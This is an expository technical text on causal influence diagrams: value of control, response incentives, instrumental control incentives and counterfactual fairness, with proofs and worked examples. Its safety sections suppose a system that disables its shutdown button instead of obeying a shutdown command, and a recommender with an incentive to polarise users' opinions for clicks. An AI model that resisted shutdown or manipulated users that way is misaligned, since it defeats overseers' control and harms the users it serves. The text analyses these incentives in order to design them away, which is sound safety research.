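Control over whether the newspaper comes is worthless to Mr Jones in every compatible model. He could use it to control the sprinkler, by watering exactly when the paper comes, but he already controls the sprinkler. He also can't learn anything about the weather from the paper, and giving the paper a new function would not change that, because the diagram has no arrow from the weather to the paper. Everitt and colleagues write in their post for the Causal Incentives Working Group that the only directed path from the newspaper to the grass contains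 a nonrequisite information link.

The 2021 criterion uses a diagram's minimal reduction, which omits the arrows from nonrequisite observations into the decision. A single-decision diagram admits positive value of control for $X$ if and only if its minimal reduction contains a directed path from $X$ to a utility. In the minimal reduction for Mr Jones, the newspaper has no outgoing arrows, so the diagram does not admit positive value of control for the newspaper.

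The result would change if the paper carrier stayed at home in bad weather, because the diagram would then have an arrow from the weather to the newspaper. If the forecast were imperfect, the paper would be a requisite observation, and its arrow into the decision would remain after the reduction. In some compatible models, Mr Jones would gain if the paper came exactly when the day was going to be dry.

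The path in the criterion can end at any utility, including one that the decision cannot affect. If Mr Jones cares about last night's football match, he would value control over the result, although the match is irrelevant to the sprinkler and does not count in the requisite-observation test.

### Why a negative result holds in every model

Assume that the minimal reduction has no directed path from $X$ to any utility. Take any compatible model and any soft intervention $g^X$, and let $\pi$ be a policy that is optimal once $g^X$ is in place. Write $\mathrm{EU}^{\min}$ for expected utility in the model that keeps all the functions but has the minimal reduction as its diagram. In this notation, the soundness proof by Everitt and colleagues is the following chain, in which $\tilde\pi$ is a second policy that enters at step 1:

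$$\begin{aligned}
\mathrm{EU}(\pi, g^X)
&= \mathrm{EU}(\tilde\pi, g^X) && (1)\\
&= \mathrm{EU}^{\min}(\tilde\pi, g^X) && (2)\\
&= \mathrm{EU}^{\min}(\tilde\pi, f^X) && (3)\\
&= \mathrm{EU}(\tilde\pi, f^X) && (4)\\
&\le \max_{\pi'} \mathrm{EU}(\pi', f^X) && (5)
\end{aligned}$$

1. With $g^X$ in place of $f^X$ we have another model compatible with the same diagram, because $g^X$ uses only the parents of $X$ and its noise. By Lemma 25, this model has an optimal policy $\tilde\pi$ that uses only requisite observations. It earns as much as $\pi$, since both are optimal.
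2. The policy $\tilde\pi$ does not use the arrows that the minimal reduction lacks, so their removal changes nothing.
3. In the minimal reduction no directed path leads from $X$ to a utility, so we can put the old function $f^X$ back without changing any utility. This is the only step that uses the assumption.
4. We restore the deleted arrows, which $\tilde\pi$ still ignores.
5. The policy $\tilde\pi$ is one of those available to the agent without the intervention, so it cannot beat the best of them.

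The agent therefore does no better with $g^X$ than it could without it. Since $g^X$ was arbitrary, the value of control on $X$ is zero.

The proof has to switch policies before it undoes the intervention. If Mr Jones waters the grass exactly when the newspaper comes, changing whether it comes also changes the grass, so step 3 would fail for his policy. Lemma 25 supplies an equally good policy that ignores the newspaper, and step 3 works for that policy.

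### Two ways to gain from control

To prove completeness, Everitt and colleagues construct a witness model for every diagram whose minimal reduction has a directed path from $X$ to a utility $U$. They consider two cases, depending on whether the path passes through the decision.

If the path from $X$ to the utility does not pass through the agent's decision, $X$ can affect the utility without the agent's help. Suppose $X$ is 0, every later variable on the path copies the one before it, and all other variables are 0. The agent then gets a utility of 0 whatever it does, but would get 1 if $X$ were set to 1. Mr Jones's wish to control the weather is an example, because the weather affects the grass directly.

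If the path passes through the decision, controlling $X$ can improve the information that reaches the agent. For example, let $Y$ be a hidden fair coin and $X$ a sensor that shows heads or tails. The agent sees the sensor, calls heads or tails, and earns 1 if the call matches the coin and 0 otherwise. The arrows are $Y \to X$, $X \to D$, $Y \to U$ and $D \to U$. The only directed path from the sensor to the utility is $X \to D \to U$. The minimal reduction keeps the arrow $X \to D$ because the sensor is requisite, since the path $X \leftarrow Y \to U$ is open.

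Suppose the sensor is right half the time, however the coin fell. Its reading is then independent of the coin, and no policy earns more than 1/2. If we replace the sensor's function with one that copies the coin, which the diagram allows because the coin is a parent of the sensor, an agent that guesses what the sensor shows is always right and earns 1. The value of control on the sensor is therefore 1/2.

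Fixing the sensor at a constant would gain the agent nothing. If the sensor always shows heads, the coin is still tails half the time and the agent cannot tell when, so its best attainable expected utility stays at 1/2. The agent wants its call to match the coin, and changing the sensor does not affect the coin, so the agent gains only if the reading varies with the coin.

For a sensor that already carries some information, fixing the reading does harm:

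| How often the sensor is right | Best attainable now | Gain if it becomes always right | Change if it always shows heads |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.10 | −0.40 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 0 | −0.50 |

The loss in the last column equals the value of information on the sensor, because a constant reading is as useless as no reading. The first row is therefore a model in which the sensor is not worth observing at all and is worth the most to control. (Fifty per cent is the worst accuracy that a sensor can have here. One that is always wrong is as good as one that is always right, since the agent can call the opposite.)

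Shachter and Heckerman make the same point with a firm that must choose its inventory before it knows the demand. The firm would like high demand, but setting the forecast to "highest demand" does not raise its profit, because the forecast then carries no information about the real demand. They define a separate quantity, the value of do, for setting a variable to its best single value, and they put it at zero for the forecast. The value of control on the forecast should be positive, because the firm can make the forecast more accurate. If the forecast has at least as many possible values as the demand, a perfect forecast reveals the demand exactly, so control of the forecast is worth as much as clairvoyance about the demand. The third column of the table likewise equals the value of information on the coin.

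A textbook section, *The Value of Information and Control*, gives an example in which controlling a variable blindly lowers expected utility. An agent has to decide whether to check for smoke and whether to report a fire, and its best policy has an expected utility of −22.6. If the agent sets whether there is smoke, without knowing whether there is a fire, expected utility falls to −23.2, because smoke no longer indicates fire. The definition with soft interventions avoids such losses by letting the agent keep the variable's original function.

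### The general witness when control improves information

For an arbitrary path from $X$ through the decision, Everitt and colleagues reuse the construction with signs and colliders that proves the requisite-observation test complete. The path reaches the decision through a requisite observation $W$, which may be $X$ itself. In that construction, the agent can earn 1 if it observes $W$ but only 0 otherwise. To show that $X$ can be worth controlling, they make $W$ uninformative at first and have an intervention on $X$ restore the information.

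In their 2019 preprint, Everitt and colleagues treat two subcases. If $X$ is the observation $W$, then $X$ is constantly 0 until the intervention makes it informative again, as with the sensor. If $X$ lies upstream of $W$, it can act as a switch. $W$ is then the product of $X$ and the sign the agent needs, so $W$ is 0 when $X = 0$ and equals the sign when $X = 1$.

Fixing a variable at a constant can be enough to help an agent. The preprint's fitness tracker has firmware that affects the accuracy of the step count, and installing a better version sets the firmware to a single value. A constant also helps an agent that sees only whether two fair bits $X$ and $Y$ differ and has to guess $Y$. With $X$ fixed at 0, the bits differ exactly when $Y = 1$, so the agent's expected utility rises from 1/2 to 1. Constant interventions can therefore be useful even when the path runs through the decision.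 They are useless for the sensor because it has to pass on information from its parent.

The 2021 proof does not account for this difference. It uses the same intervention for every path through the decision, changing $X$ from the constant 0 to the constant 1, which gives the agent no new information when $X$ is a variable like the sensor. The preprint treats observations separately, which repairs the proof for the sensor itself, but its switch fails if $X$ lies between the source of the information and $W$. A single construction handles all these cases. $X$ carries an on/off signal in addition to its value in the earlier construction, and the variables on the path pass the signal on to $W$, which takes its usual value if the signal is on and is 0 otherwise. In the witness model the signal is always off, and the best attainable expected utility is 0. The intervention raises it to 1 by turning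 the signal on, leaving the rest of the function for $X$ unchanged. The criterion is therefore complete, as the theorem states.

### Intervention incentives

The 2019 preprint called positive value of control an "intervention incentive". It avoided "control incentive" because an incentive to control something should help predict what an agent does, and an agent can act only on variables downstream of its decision. "Intervention" suggested a change from outside the model. *Progress on Causal Influence Diagrams*, by Everitt, Carey and colleagues, records the change back to the older term, "value of control".

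The preprint also separates incentives for direct control from incentives for better information, as in the two cases above. One variable can have both. In the fitness example, physical activity is worth controlling directly, while the step count is worth controlling only to make it more accurate. The estimate of walking distance is not worth controlling, because no formula for it could add information to the step count.

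The value of information and the value of control often go together, but the preprint gives an example of each without the other. Dirty gym clothes are evidence of exercise, so a system that recommends calories could benefit from observing them. But making the clothes dirty by other means improves nobody's fitness, and the diagram has no directed path from the clothes to fitness, so there is no value in controlling them. Conversely, a system that already knows the tracker's firmware gains nothing useful from learning how skilled its designer was, but a more skilled designer could have built a more accurate tracker.

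As an application to AI safety, the preprint considers a system that answers questions and earns a reward for correct answers. People read the answers and act on them, so a prediction that a company will go bankrupt may help to bankrupt it. The diagram has a directed path from the state of the world to the reward, so control over the world is possibly valuable to the system. Stuart Armstrong proposed in 2017 to choose at random between two modes. In one, people read the answer and the reward is always 0. This cuts every arrow into the reward, so control over the world has no value to the system in any compatible model. In the other mode, nobody reads the answer, and the system earns its reward by matching what later turns out to be true. Control over the world is still possibly valuable in this mode, because the path from the world to the reward remains and the definition includes variables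 that the agent's decision cannot influence.

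## 2020–2025: testing whether an optimal decision must respond to a variable

In 2020, Carey and colleagues argued that the value of information overstates what shapes an agent's behaviour. Their example was a pilot whose altitude sensors are broken beyond repair. She would fly better if she knew her altitude, so altitude has positive value of information for her, but she cannot learn it, so none of her decisions will depend on it. They proposed the concept of a response incentive for variables that an agent has both the means and a reason to take into account.

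They illustrate response incentives with a lecturer who wants her students to do well in a test and must decide whether to put a lecture online. She knows how many graduate students are in the class, and this number affects attendance, so she can respond to it and has a reason to. She also knows the reviews of her latest paper, but they don't affect the test results. Student illness does, but she cannot know in advance who will fall ill. Only the number of graduate students has a response incentive.

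Formally, a policy **responds** to an environment variable $X$ if there are an intervention $\text{do}(X=x)$ and a noise value $\varepsilon$ such that

$$D_x(\varepsilon) \neq D(\varepsilon).$$

An agent responds to $X$ if setting $X$ to some value $x$ would change its decision while the noise stays fixed. An agent that decides by tossing its own coin therefore does not respond to anything. An agent can respond to $X$ without observing it, since the change may reach the agent through other variables.

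A model has a **response incentive** on $X$ if and only if all of its optimal policies respond to $X$.

### The path criterion

A single-decision diagram admits a response incentive on $X$ if and only if its minimal reduction, which omits the arrows from nonrequisite observations into the decision $D$, contains a directed path from $X$ to $D$ (Everitt and colleagues, Theorem 12). The equivalent 2020 version of the theorem requires $X$ to be a requisite observation or an ancestor of one.

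The criterion requires the diagram's arrows to be causal upstream of the decision too. If two variables $X$ and $Y$ are always equal and the agent sees only $X$, the data look the same whether $Y$ causes $X$ or $X$ causes $Y$. But the agent can respond to an intervention on $Y$ only if $Y$ causes $X$.

The soundness proof is short. Suppose that the minimal reduction has no directed path from $X$ to $D$.

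1. By Lemma 25, every compatible model has an optimal policy $\tilde\pi$ that uses only requisite observations.
2. None of these observations is $X$ or a descendant of $X$, because otherwise the minimal reduction would contain a path from $X$ to $D$.
3. An intervention on $X$ therefore changes none of the inputs to $\tilde\pi$, and $D_x(\varepsilon) = D(\varepsilon)$ for all $x$ and $\varepsilon$.

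So $\tilde\pi$ is an optimal policy that does not respond to $X$, and the model has no response incentive on $X$.

### A witness with a switch

For completeness, every diagram with such a path needs a compatible model in which all optimal policies respond to $X$. The path enters the decision through a requisite observation $W$. The construction with signs and colliders from the value of information already gives a model in which the agent has to match a hidden sign $S^m$ and needs $W$ to work it out. Everitt and colleagues add $X$ to this model as a switch. The path from $X$ to $W$ meets the path from the first source $S^0$ to $W$ at some variable $Z$, and they set

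$$X = 1, \qquad Z = X \cdot S^0, \qquad W = Z.$$

While $X$ is 1, $W$ shows $S^0$. The agent multiplies it by the comparisons it observes, obtains $S^m$ and earns 1. Under $\text{do}(X=0)$, $W$ is 0 whatever the value of $S^0$, so the agent's decision is independent of $S^m$. For every optimal policy, then,

$$\mathbb{E}[S^m \cdot D] = 1 \qquad \text{but} \qquad \mathbb{E}[S^m \cdot D_{X=0}] = 0.$$

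If $D_{X=0}$ were equal to $D$ under all noise values, the two averages would be equal. They differ, so every optimal policy responds to $X$. When $X$ lies on the path from $S^0$ to $W$, it copies the variable before it instead of being constantly 1, and setting it to 0 has the same effect.

In the simplest case, a display shows how a fair coin fell, and the agent earns 1 for calling the coin correctly. The display has a power switch $X$, which is always on, so observing the switch doesn't help the agent. If someone turned it off, the display would go blank. An optimal policy can make any call when the display is blank, because this never happens in the model. But that call can't match both heads and tails, so for some noise value turning the switch off would change the agent's call, which means the switch has a response incentive.

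### Predicting grades

The main example of Everitt and colleagues is a university that uses a system to predict the grades of its applicants. The system sees each applicant's gender and high school, and its utility is the accuracy of the prediction. The diagram assumes that race affects which high school an applicant attended, and that gender affects nothing except the system's input:

- race → high school → education → grade → accuracy
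- high school → predicted grade ← gender
- predicted grade → accuracy

To test gender, we condition on the decision, which is the predicted grade, and on the other observation, high school. Conditioning on the decision blocks the path from gender through the predicted grade to accuracy. The decision is also a collider between gender and high school, so conditioning on it opens a path from gender through high school to accuracy, but conditioning on high school blocks that path. Gender is therefore nonrequisite. High school is requisite, because nothing blocks the path from it through education and grade to accuracy.

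The minimal reduction removes the arrow from gender but not the one from high school. It still contains the path race → high school → predicted grade, so a response incentive on race is possible. No compatible model has a response incentive on gender.

To remove the possible incentive on race, the university can stop showing the system the high school. This cuts the only path from race to the prediction. But race now has possible value of information, since the system no longer has the school to tell it what race would reveal about the grade. The two tests give opposite answers on race in both versions:

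| Variable | Value of information, school shown | Response incentive, school shown | Value of information, school hidden | Response incentive, school hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Race | Impossible | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| Gender | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible | Impossible |
| High school | Possible | Possible | Possible | Impossible |
| Education, grade | Possible | Impossible | Possible | Impossible |

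A model with invented numbers has every incentive on race that the table lists as possible. It has two racial groups of equal size and two schools, North and South. North takes 80% of group 1 and 20% of group 2, and South takes the rest. Later, 90% of North's students and 30% of South's get a high grade. The system has to predict "high" or "low".

- *School shown.* The only optimal policy predicts "high" for North and "low" for South, and is right 80% of the time. Adding race to the inputs would not change any prediction. But an applicant of the other race might have gone to the other school and received the other prediction, so there is a response incentive on race.
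- *School hidden.* The best policy predicts "high" for everybody and is right 60% of the time. If the system could see race, it would predict "high" for group 1 and "low" for group 2, and be right 68% of the time. The value of information on race is therefore 0.08.

The redesign removes the response incentive but lowers accuracy by 20 percentage points, and it works only while the system has no other source of information about race. Everitt and colleagues warn that a system can gain access to a sensitive attribute through an unforeseen correlation with one of its inputs. They suggest that the value of information can help detect this danger early, because it identifies attributes the system would use if it had access to them.

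### Counterfactual fairness

Kusner and colleagues proposed in 2017 that a decision is fair to a person if it would have been the same had a sensitive attribute, such as race, been different. In the notation of influence models, a policy $\pi$ is **counterfactually fair** with respect to an attribute $A$ if

$$\Pr\nolimits_\pi(D_{a'} = d \mid \mathbf{pa}^D, a) = \Pr\nolimits_\pi(D = d \mid \mathbf{pa}^D, a)$$

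for every decision $d$, all attribute values $a$ and $a'$, and all observations $\mathbf{pa}^D$ that can occur together with $a$. To compute the left side, we take a person with attribute $a$ and observations $\mathbf{pa}^D$, infer what we can about the noise, and then change the attribute to $a'$ while keeping that noise.

Kusner and colleagues showed that a policy can be counterfactually unfair with respect to $A$ only if $A$ is an ancestor of the decision. Race and gender both meet this condition when the system sees the school. Response incentives distinguish the two by whether good predictions require the unfairness. By Theorem 14 of Everitt and colleagues, a model has a response incentive on $A$ exactly when all its optimal policies are counterfactually unfair with respect to $A$.

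The theorem applies to a particular model, while the path criterion uses only the model's diagram. Everitt and colleagues write that the predictor "is incentivised" to be counterfactually unfair with respect to race, but the diagram shows only that such an incentive is possible. The same diagram would fit if North and South taught equally well, and a system that ignored the school would then be optimal.

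Even when a response incentive is present, its size may be impossible to measure. In the model above, an intervention that moved applicants from group 2 to group 1 would change the prediction for between 60% and 100% of them. The exact share depends on which school each applicant would have attended under each value of race, and nobody can observe one person under both. Carey lists this among the concept's limitations because the graph can rule out a response incentive, but data cannot determine its strength without further assumptions.

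Using a sensitive attribute as an input is different from having a response incentive on it. Suppose that a test $C$ of whether an applicant is qualified, $Y$, gives the right result for group 0 and the reverse for group 1, so that $C = X \oplus Y$, where $X$ is the group. Half the applicants in each group are qualified, and 90% of all applicants belong to group 1. A system that sees only the test result does best to reverse it, which gives the right prediction 90% of the time. Changing an applicant's group would flip the test result and therefore the prediction, so there is a response incentive on the group. A system that also sees the group can correct each result and always predict $Y$. Changing the group would then change both the test result and the correction, leaving the prediction the same. Observing the group therefore raises the system's accuracy by 0.1 and removes the response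 incentive.

Carey describes materiality as a special case of the response incentive. This is true of the graphical tests, because a diagram in which an observation can be material also admits a response incentive on that observation. The corrected test shows that the relationship does not hold for individual models.

Another objection to counterfactual fairness is that some influences of a sensitive attribute are acceptable. Carey and colleagues discuss the example of a system that estimates a person's risk of car accidents from their address and marital status, where race affects the address. One might consider address a reasonable basis for the estimate, even if race influences it. Refined definitions count only the influence along paths that someone has marked as unfair. Carey and colleagues left a matching version of the response incentive to future work.

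They also describe a rule that doesn't require marking paths. It counts an attribute as a source of unfair incentives only if the attribute has both value of information and a response incentive. In the grade example, this rule would clear race in both versions of the system, even the one in which the only optimal predictor is counterfactually unfair. The rule suits someone who objects to a system that gains from inferring race, but not someone who objects to any effect of race on the prediction.

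### A gap in the fairness theorem

The proof that a response incentive makes all optimal policies unfair has a gap, and the theorem fails for some policies that randomise. Everitt and colleagues argue by contraposition, starting from a fair optimal policy $\pi$. They construct a policy $\pi^*$ that, for each set of observations, always takes the lowest-numbered decision that $\pi$ takes with positive probability. They then claim that $\pi^*$ does not respond to $A$. But they have proved only that $\pi$ can take the same decisions before and after a change of $A$ if we pool all the observations the change can lead to. $\pi$ may still behave differently for each of these observations, and then $\pi^*$ may too.

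In one counterexample, the attribute $A$ is 0 for everyone, $C$ and $S$ are independent fair coins, and the agent earns 1 for guessing $S$ correctly. The agent sees a display that shows $S$ if $A = 1$ or $C$ lands heads, and is blank otherwise.

- *There is a response incentive on $A$.* Every optimal policy calls what the display shows, if it shows anything. With a blank display, any call is right half the time. Setting $A$ to 1 would turn a blank display into one that shows $S$, and whatever the agent called before, there is a value of $S$ for which it would now call something else.
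- *Some optimal policy is counterfactually fair.* Let the agent toss its own fair coin when the display is blank. It then calls heads with probability 1/2. If $A$ had been 1, it would have called $S$, which is also heads with probability 1/2 given that the display was blank. When the display was not blank, setting $A$ to 1 changes nothing.

The 2020 paper and Carey's thesis contain the same step. It is valid for policies that do not randomise, since such a policy takes only one decision for each set of observations. (This assumes that all noise values in the model have positive probability.)

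The theorem also holds for randomised policies if every value of $A$ can occur together with any values of the other noise variables. Take a fair policy and a decision $d$, and consider the observations for which the policy picks $d$ with the highest probability, $p$. By fairness, the average probability of $d$ after a change of $A$ is still $p$. Since the probability is never above $p$, it must be exactly $p$ every time. A change of $A$ therefore never leads out of this group of observations. It never leads into the group either, because changing $A$ back would then lead out. Setting the group aside and repeating the argument for each next highest probability shows that a change of $A$ never alters the probability of any decision, so $\pi^*$ does not respond to $A$. The theorem therefore applies to race or gender if every group occurs in all circumstances that the model covers. The counterexample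 works only because nobody in it has $A = 1$.

### Ties between optimal policies

A negative result on $X$ means that every compatible model has an optimal policy that ignores $X$. But the agent may follow another optimal policy that does respond to $X$. Suppose South's students get high grades half the time instead of 30% of the time. Then "high" and "low" are equally good predictions for an applicant from South. A system that predicts "high" for women from South and "low" for men from South is optimal but counterfactually unfair with respect to gender. There is still no response incentive on gender, because predicting "high" for everyone from South does equally well.

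Exact ties like this may be rare, but a near-tie has much the same effect on a system that is only close to optimal. If 51% of South's students get high grades and half of them are men, the error rate of the policy that uses gender is only half a percentage point higher.

The full diagram sometimes supports a stronger conclusion. It has no directed path from education to the prediction, so no policy, optimal or not, can respond to education. For gender, the test has to rely on the agent being able to ignore an input. If the university stops showing the system the applicant's gender, no policy can respond to gender either, and the best attainable accuracy stays the same.

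Ties can also hide a dependence on several variables together. In the earlier example, the player sees two gauges that both show exactly how a coin fell. One optimal policy uses only the first gauge and another uses only the second, so neither gauge has a response incentive, even though every optimal policy must respond to at least one of them.

Carey's thesis contains an extended version of the 2021 paper, *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact*, which also appeared as a journal-length paper in 2025. The thesis defines response incentives for sets of variables. A set has a response incentive if, under every optimal policy, some joint intervention on the set would change the decision. The pair of gauges meets this definition. The graphical criterion is almost the same, and requires a path to the decision from at least one member of the set.

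The new definition also replaces hard interventions with soft ones, but this doesn't change which variables have a response incentive. If a soft intervention changes the decision under some noise value, fixing the variables at the values they take in that case changes it too.

The completeness proof in the thesis reuses the 2021 model with the switch, but that model does not fit the thesis's stricter convention for arrows. The repair described for the value of information also works here, because it keeps the two averages in the proof close to 1 and 0, so every optimal policy must still respond to the variable.

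### Shutdown commands

A response incentive can also be desirable. Everitt and colleagues give the example of a shutdown button, to which an AI system should respond. A negative test result is then a problem, because it means that in every compatible model, some optimal policy ignores the button. This happens, for instance, when the command is nonrequisite because it depends only on facts that the system observes for itself and has no effect except through the system's decision.

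A response incentive on the shutdown command also does not guarantee that the system shuts down, because the definition does not specify how the decision must change. Suppose that a system earns 1 for finishing a task, but 0.9 if it first disables its shutdown button. If someone gives the command while the button works, the system earns 0. The only optimal policy is to disable the button if there is a command and otherwise carry on with the task. This system has a response incentive on the command, yet it never shuts down. Carey therefore uses a more specific condition, obedience, which requires the system to shut down whenever it receives the command.

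## 2020–2025: testing whether the decision affects utility through a variable

In 2020, Carey and colleagues also objected to using the value of control to predict what an agent will do. A chess program would always value its opponent's resignation, because a resignation wins the game. But if none of the program's moves can cause one, this value doesn't help predict how it will play. They proposed a new concept, the control incentive, for variables that an agent has both a reason and the means to influence. The 2021 paper renamed it the **instrumental control incentive**.

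### The effect that passes through one variable

Everitt and colleagues illustrate the concept with a system that chooses which posts to show a user and earns a reward for clicks. Its designers want it to adapt to the user's interests, but they don't want it to change the user's opinions in order to get more clicks. The diagram has these arrows:

- posts → clicks
- posts → influenced opinions → clicks
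- original opinions → influenced opinions
- original opinions → model of opinions → posts

The arrow from the model of opinions to the posts is an information link, since the system uses the model to make its choice.

Suppose that the user starts out moderate and the system chooses between a neutral post and a polarising one. The polarising post always makes the user polarised, and the neutral post leaves the user moderate. With invented numbers, the chance of a click is:

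| | Moderate user | Polarised user |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral post | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Polarising post | 0.4 | 0.9 |

The optimal policy shows the polarising post and earns 0.9, while the neutral post earns 0.5. The difference of 0.4 does not tell us how much the change in opinion contributes, because the post differs as well. To isolate the effect through a variable $X$, we build a counterfactual in two stages:

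1. Let $X_d(\varepsilon)$ be the value that $X$ would take under noise $\varepsilon$ if the decision were $d$. If $d$ is the neutral post, the user stays moderate.
2. Keep the decision that the policy actually makes, and set $X$ to the value from stage 1. The resulting utility is
$$\mathcal{U}_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}_x(\varepsilon), \quad \text{where } x = X_d(\varepsilon).$$

This is a nested counterfactual, because one intervention uses a value that comes from another. In the example, the user sees the polarising post but has the opinion they would have had after seeing a neutral post, so the chance of a click is 0.4. The polarising post beats the neutral one only because it changes the user's opinion.

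In *Incentives from a causal perspective*, Everitt, Fox and colleagues explain the idea with two copies of the decision, one of which acts only through $X$. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if what this copy does matters to the agent.

Judea Pearl introduced the same quantity in 2001 as the natural indirect effect. It is the change in the outcome when the decision stays at a baseline and $X$ moves to the value it would have had under another decision. For the recommender, the baseline is the optimal policy, and the natural indirect effect of switching to the neutral post is $0.4 - 0.9 = -0.5$. If we start from the neutral post instead and give the user the opinion that a polarising post would have produced, the effect is $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$. The effect through a variable depends on the baseline policy, in this case because a polarised user raises utility more when the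 post is polarising than when it is neutral.

### The definition and its versions

A decision context $\mathbf{pa}^D$ is a set of values for everything the agent observes. By the 2021 definition, a model has an instrumental control incentive on $X$ in this context if every optimal policy $\pi$ satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi}[\mathcal{U}_{X_d} \mid \mathbf{pa}^D].$$

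The definition doesn't specify whether its condition must hold for every alternative decision $d$ or only for some $d$. It must mean some $d$, because the two sides are equal when $d$ is the decision that the policy takes anyway. It also doesn't specify whether the same $d$ must make the two sides differ for all optimal policies.

Whether $d$ is fixed or can depend on the policy matters when several policies are optimal. Suppose that a transmitter picks one of two channels, a receiver automatically switches to the same channel, and the message arrives only if the channels match. Both choices are optimal. If the transmitter uses one channel while the receiver is set as if the transmitter had picked the other, the message is lost. So every optimal policy relies on its effect on the receiver, but no single $d$ shows this for all of them. If $d$ is channel 1, for example, the comparison doesn't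 change the utility of the policy that always picks channel 1. From here on, we let $d$ depend on the policy. Under this definition, the transmitter has an instrumental control incentive on the receiver's channel.

A definition that lets the context depend on the policy applies to the same models as one that fixes the context first. Suppose that in each context some optimal policy has no effect on expected utility through $X$. An agent could follow the appropriate one of these policies in each context, and the combined policy would still be optimal and would have no such effect in any context.

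The extended version in Carey's thesis keeps the inequality, the fixed context, the unspecified $d$ and the condition on all optimal policies, but replaces $X$ with a set of variables. This helps when an agent has two ways to reach the same end. Suppose a single decision by a system changes both a user's opinion of a product and a friend's recommendation, and either change is enough for a sale. Undoing one change does not prevent the sale but undoing both does, so the system has an instrumental control incentive on the pair of variables but not on either one alone.

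### The path criterion

A single-decision diagram admits an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision to a utility node that passes through $X$ (Theorem 18 of the 2021 paper). The path may end at $X$, so an incentive is possible for clicks as well as for influenced opinions. None is possible for the original opinions, because the posts cannot change them.

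Unlike the tests for control and response, this test does not need the minimal reduction, because the reduction removes only arrows into the decision, and a path that starts at the decision can never return to it.

To prove soundness, suppose that the diagram has no such path. Then at least one of the following holds:

1. *$X$ is not a descendant of the decision.* Setting the decision to $d$ leaves $X$ as it was, so $X_d(\varepsilon) = X(\varepsilon)$. Setting $X$ to the value it already has changes nothing.
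2. *$X$ is neither a utility nor an ancestor of one.* Whatever value $X$ takes, all the utilities stay the same.

In both cases $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}(\varepsilon) = \mathcal{U}(\varepsilon)$ for every $d$ and every noise value $\varepsilon$, so the expectations in the definition are equal in every context and the incentive is absent from every compatible model.

This proof does not assume that the policy is optimal, so even a badly trained agent, or one that decides at random, has no effect on its utility through $X$. Ties between optimal policies therefore cannot weaken a negative result here, although they can for response incentives.

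The criterion is complete because any diagram with a directed path $D \to Z_1 \to \cdots \to Z_n = U$ on which $X$ is one of the $Z_i$ admits a model with the incentive. In this model, the decision is 0 or 1, every later variable on the path copies the one before it, and everything else is 0. The utility then equals the decision, so the only optimal policy is to choose 1. If $X$ had the value it would take under $d = 0$, the variables after it would copy that 0 and the utility would be 0 instead of 1, so the model has the incentive. Under Carey's stricter convention for arrows, this model needs the same repair as the earlier ones.

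In this witness model, the value of control on $X$ is zero because the agent's decision already sets $X$ to its best value. In the chess example, by contrast, control over the resignation has positive value, but the program has no instrumental control incentive on it. The graphical criterion for an instrumental control incentive is nevertheless stricter than the one for positive value of control. Any $X$ that meets it has a directed path, not passing through the decision, to a utility, so the diagram also admits positive value of control.

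The converse fails for the question-answering system whose answers nobody reads. Controlling the world could be valuable to it, but the diagram has no path from the answer to the world, so the system cannot have an instrumental control incentive on the world, whatever the reward function.

### Rewarding predicted clicks

To remove the recommender's incentive to manipulate opinions, Everitt and colleagues propose rewarding it for predicted clicks instead of real ones. The prediction uses the posts and the model of the user's original opinions. No directed path from the decision to the reward now passes through the influenced opinions, so no compatible model has an instrumental control incentive on them. An incentive on predicted clicks remains possible, which is desirable because the system should still look for posts that the user likes.

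In the numerical example, a correct predictor for moderate users assigns 0.5 to the neutral post and 0.4 to the polarising post. The system shows the neutral post and the user stays moderate, but the real click rate falls from 0.9 to 0.5.

The redesign works only if the prediction is about the original user. Suppose the designers train the predictor on records of an earlier system that showed both kinds of post. Users clicked on 90% of the polarising posts, because those posts had polarised them, and on 50% of the neutral ones. A system that maximises this prediction shows polarising posts, as the original system did. The system still has no instrumental control incentive on opinions, because a change in this user's opinion would not change the prediction. But the prediction already includes the average effect of such changes. Everitt and colleagues warn of this problem for a series of posts,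 where reading the earlier posts can affect clicks on the later ones. They suggest training the predictor to estimate how many clicks each post would get if the user saw it on its own.

The same problem can arise from the way we draw an existing system. Carey gives an example that he credits to Paul Christiano. A Q-learner estimates the future reward of each action in the current state and takes the action with the highest estimate. If we draw it as an agent that maximises the reward, the next state lies on a path from the decision to the reward, so an instrumental control incentive on that state is possible. We could instead treat only the part that picks the highest estimate as the agent, with the estimate as its utility. The estimate depends only on the current state and the action, so the next state is a side effect and the incentive is impossible. Both diagrams describe the same system,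 and its influence on the next state is equally finely tuned to the reward in both cases.

The thesis proposes a different reward, called hypothetical clicks. The system is rewarded for the clicks its posts would get if the user held the opinions that some inert posts would have produced. This reward is the nested counterfactual $\mathcal{U}_{X_d}$, with the inert posts as $d$. In the example, it is 0.4 for the polarising post and 0.5 for the neutral one, so the system again chooses the neutral post.

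Nobody can observe hypothetical clicks directly, because real users click according to their actual opinions. In the example, a polarising post always polarises, so there are no data on how moderate users react to one, and the 0.4 has to be assumed. Carey cites 2022 work in which Carroll and colleagues infer hypothetical clicks from gradual shifts in behaviour over long sequences of interaction, under further assumptions about how users behave.

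Designers can also remove the incentive without removing the path. A method called utility indifference gives an AI system a compensating reward if it receives a shutdown instruction. If the system would get a utility of 10 by continuing and 2 by shutting down, a compensation of 8 makes its expected utility the same with or without the instruction, so it gains nothing by influencing the instruction. But the path from its decision through the instruction to its utility remains, so the graphical test still returns "possible". The method removes the incentive only if the compensation is exact, and the graph cannot show whether it is.

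### The sign and size of the effect

The definition requires only that the two expectations differ, so an effect of one click in a million counts as much as one of 0.5, and a harmful effect counts as much as a useful one. Suppose polarising posts are unpopular, with a click chance of 0.2 for moderate users and 0.3 for polarised ones, while the neutral post keeps its earlier chances of 0.5 and 0.6. The system now shows the neutral post and gets 0.5 expected clicks. It would get 0.6 if the user had the opinion that a polarising post would have produced. The model therefore has an instrumental control incentive on opinions, although the system leaves them unchanged and gets fewer clicks as a result. Carey describes the incentive as a sign that performance would fall if the policy lost its effect on the variable, but in this example performance would rise.

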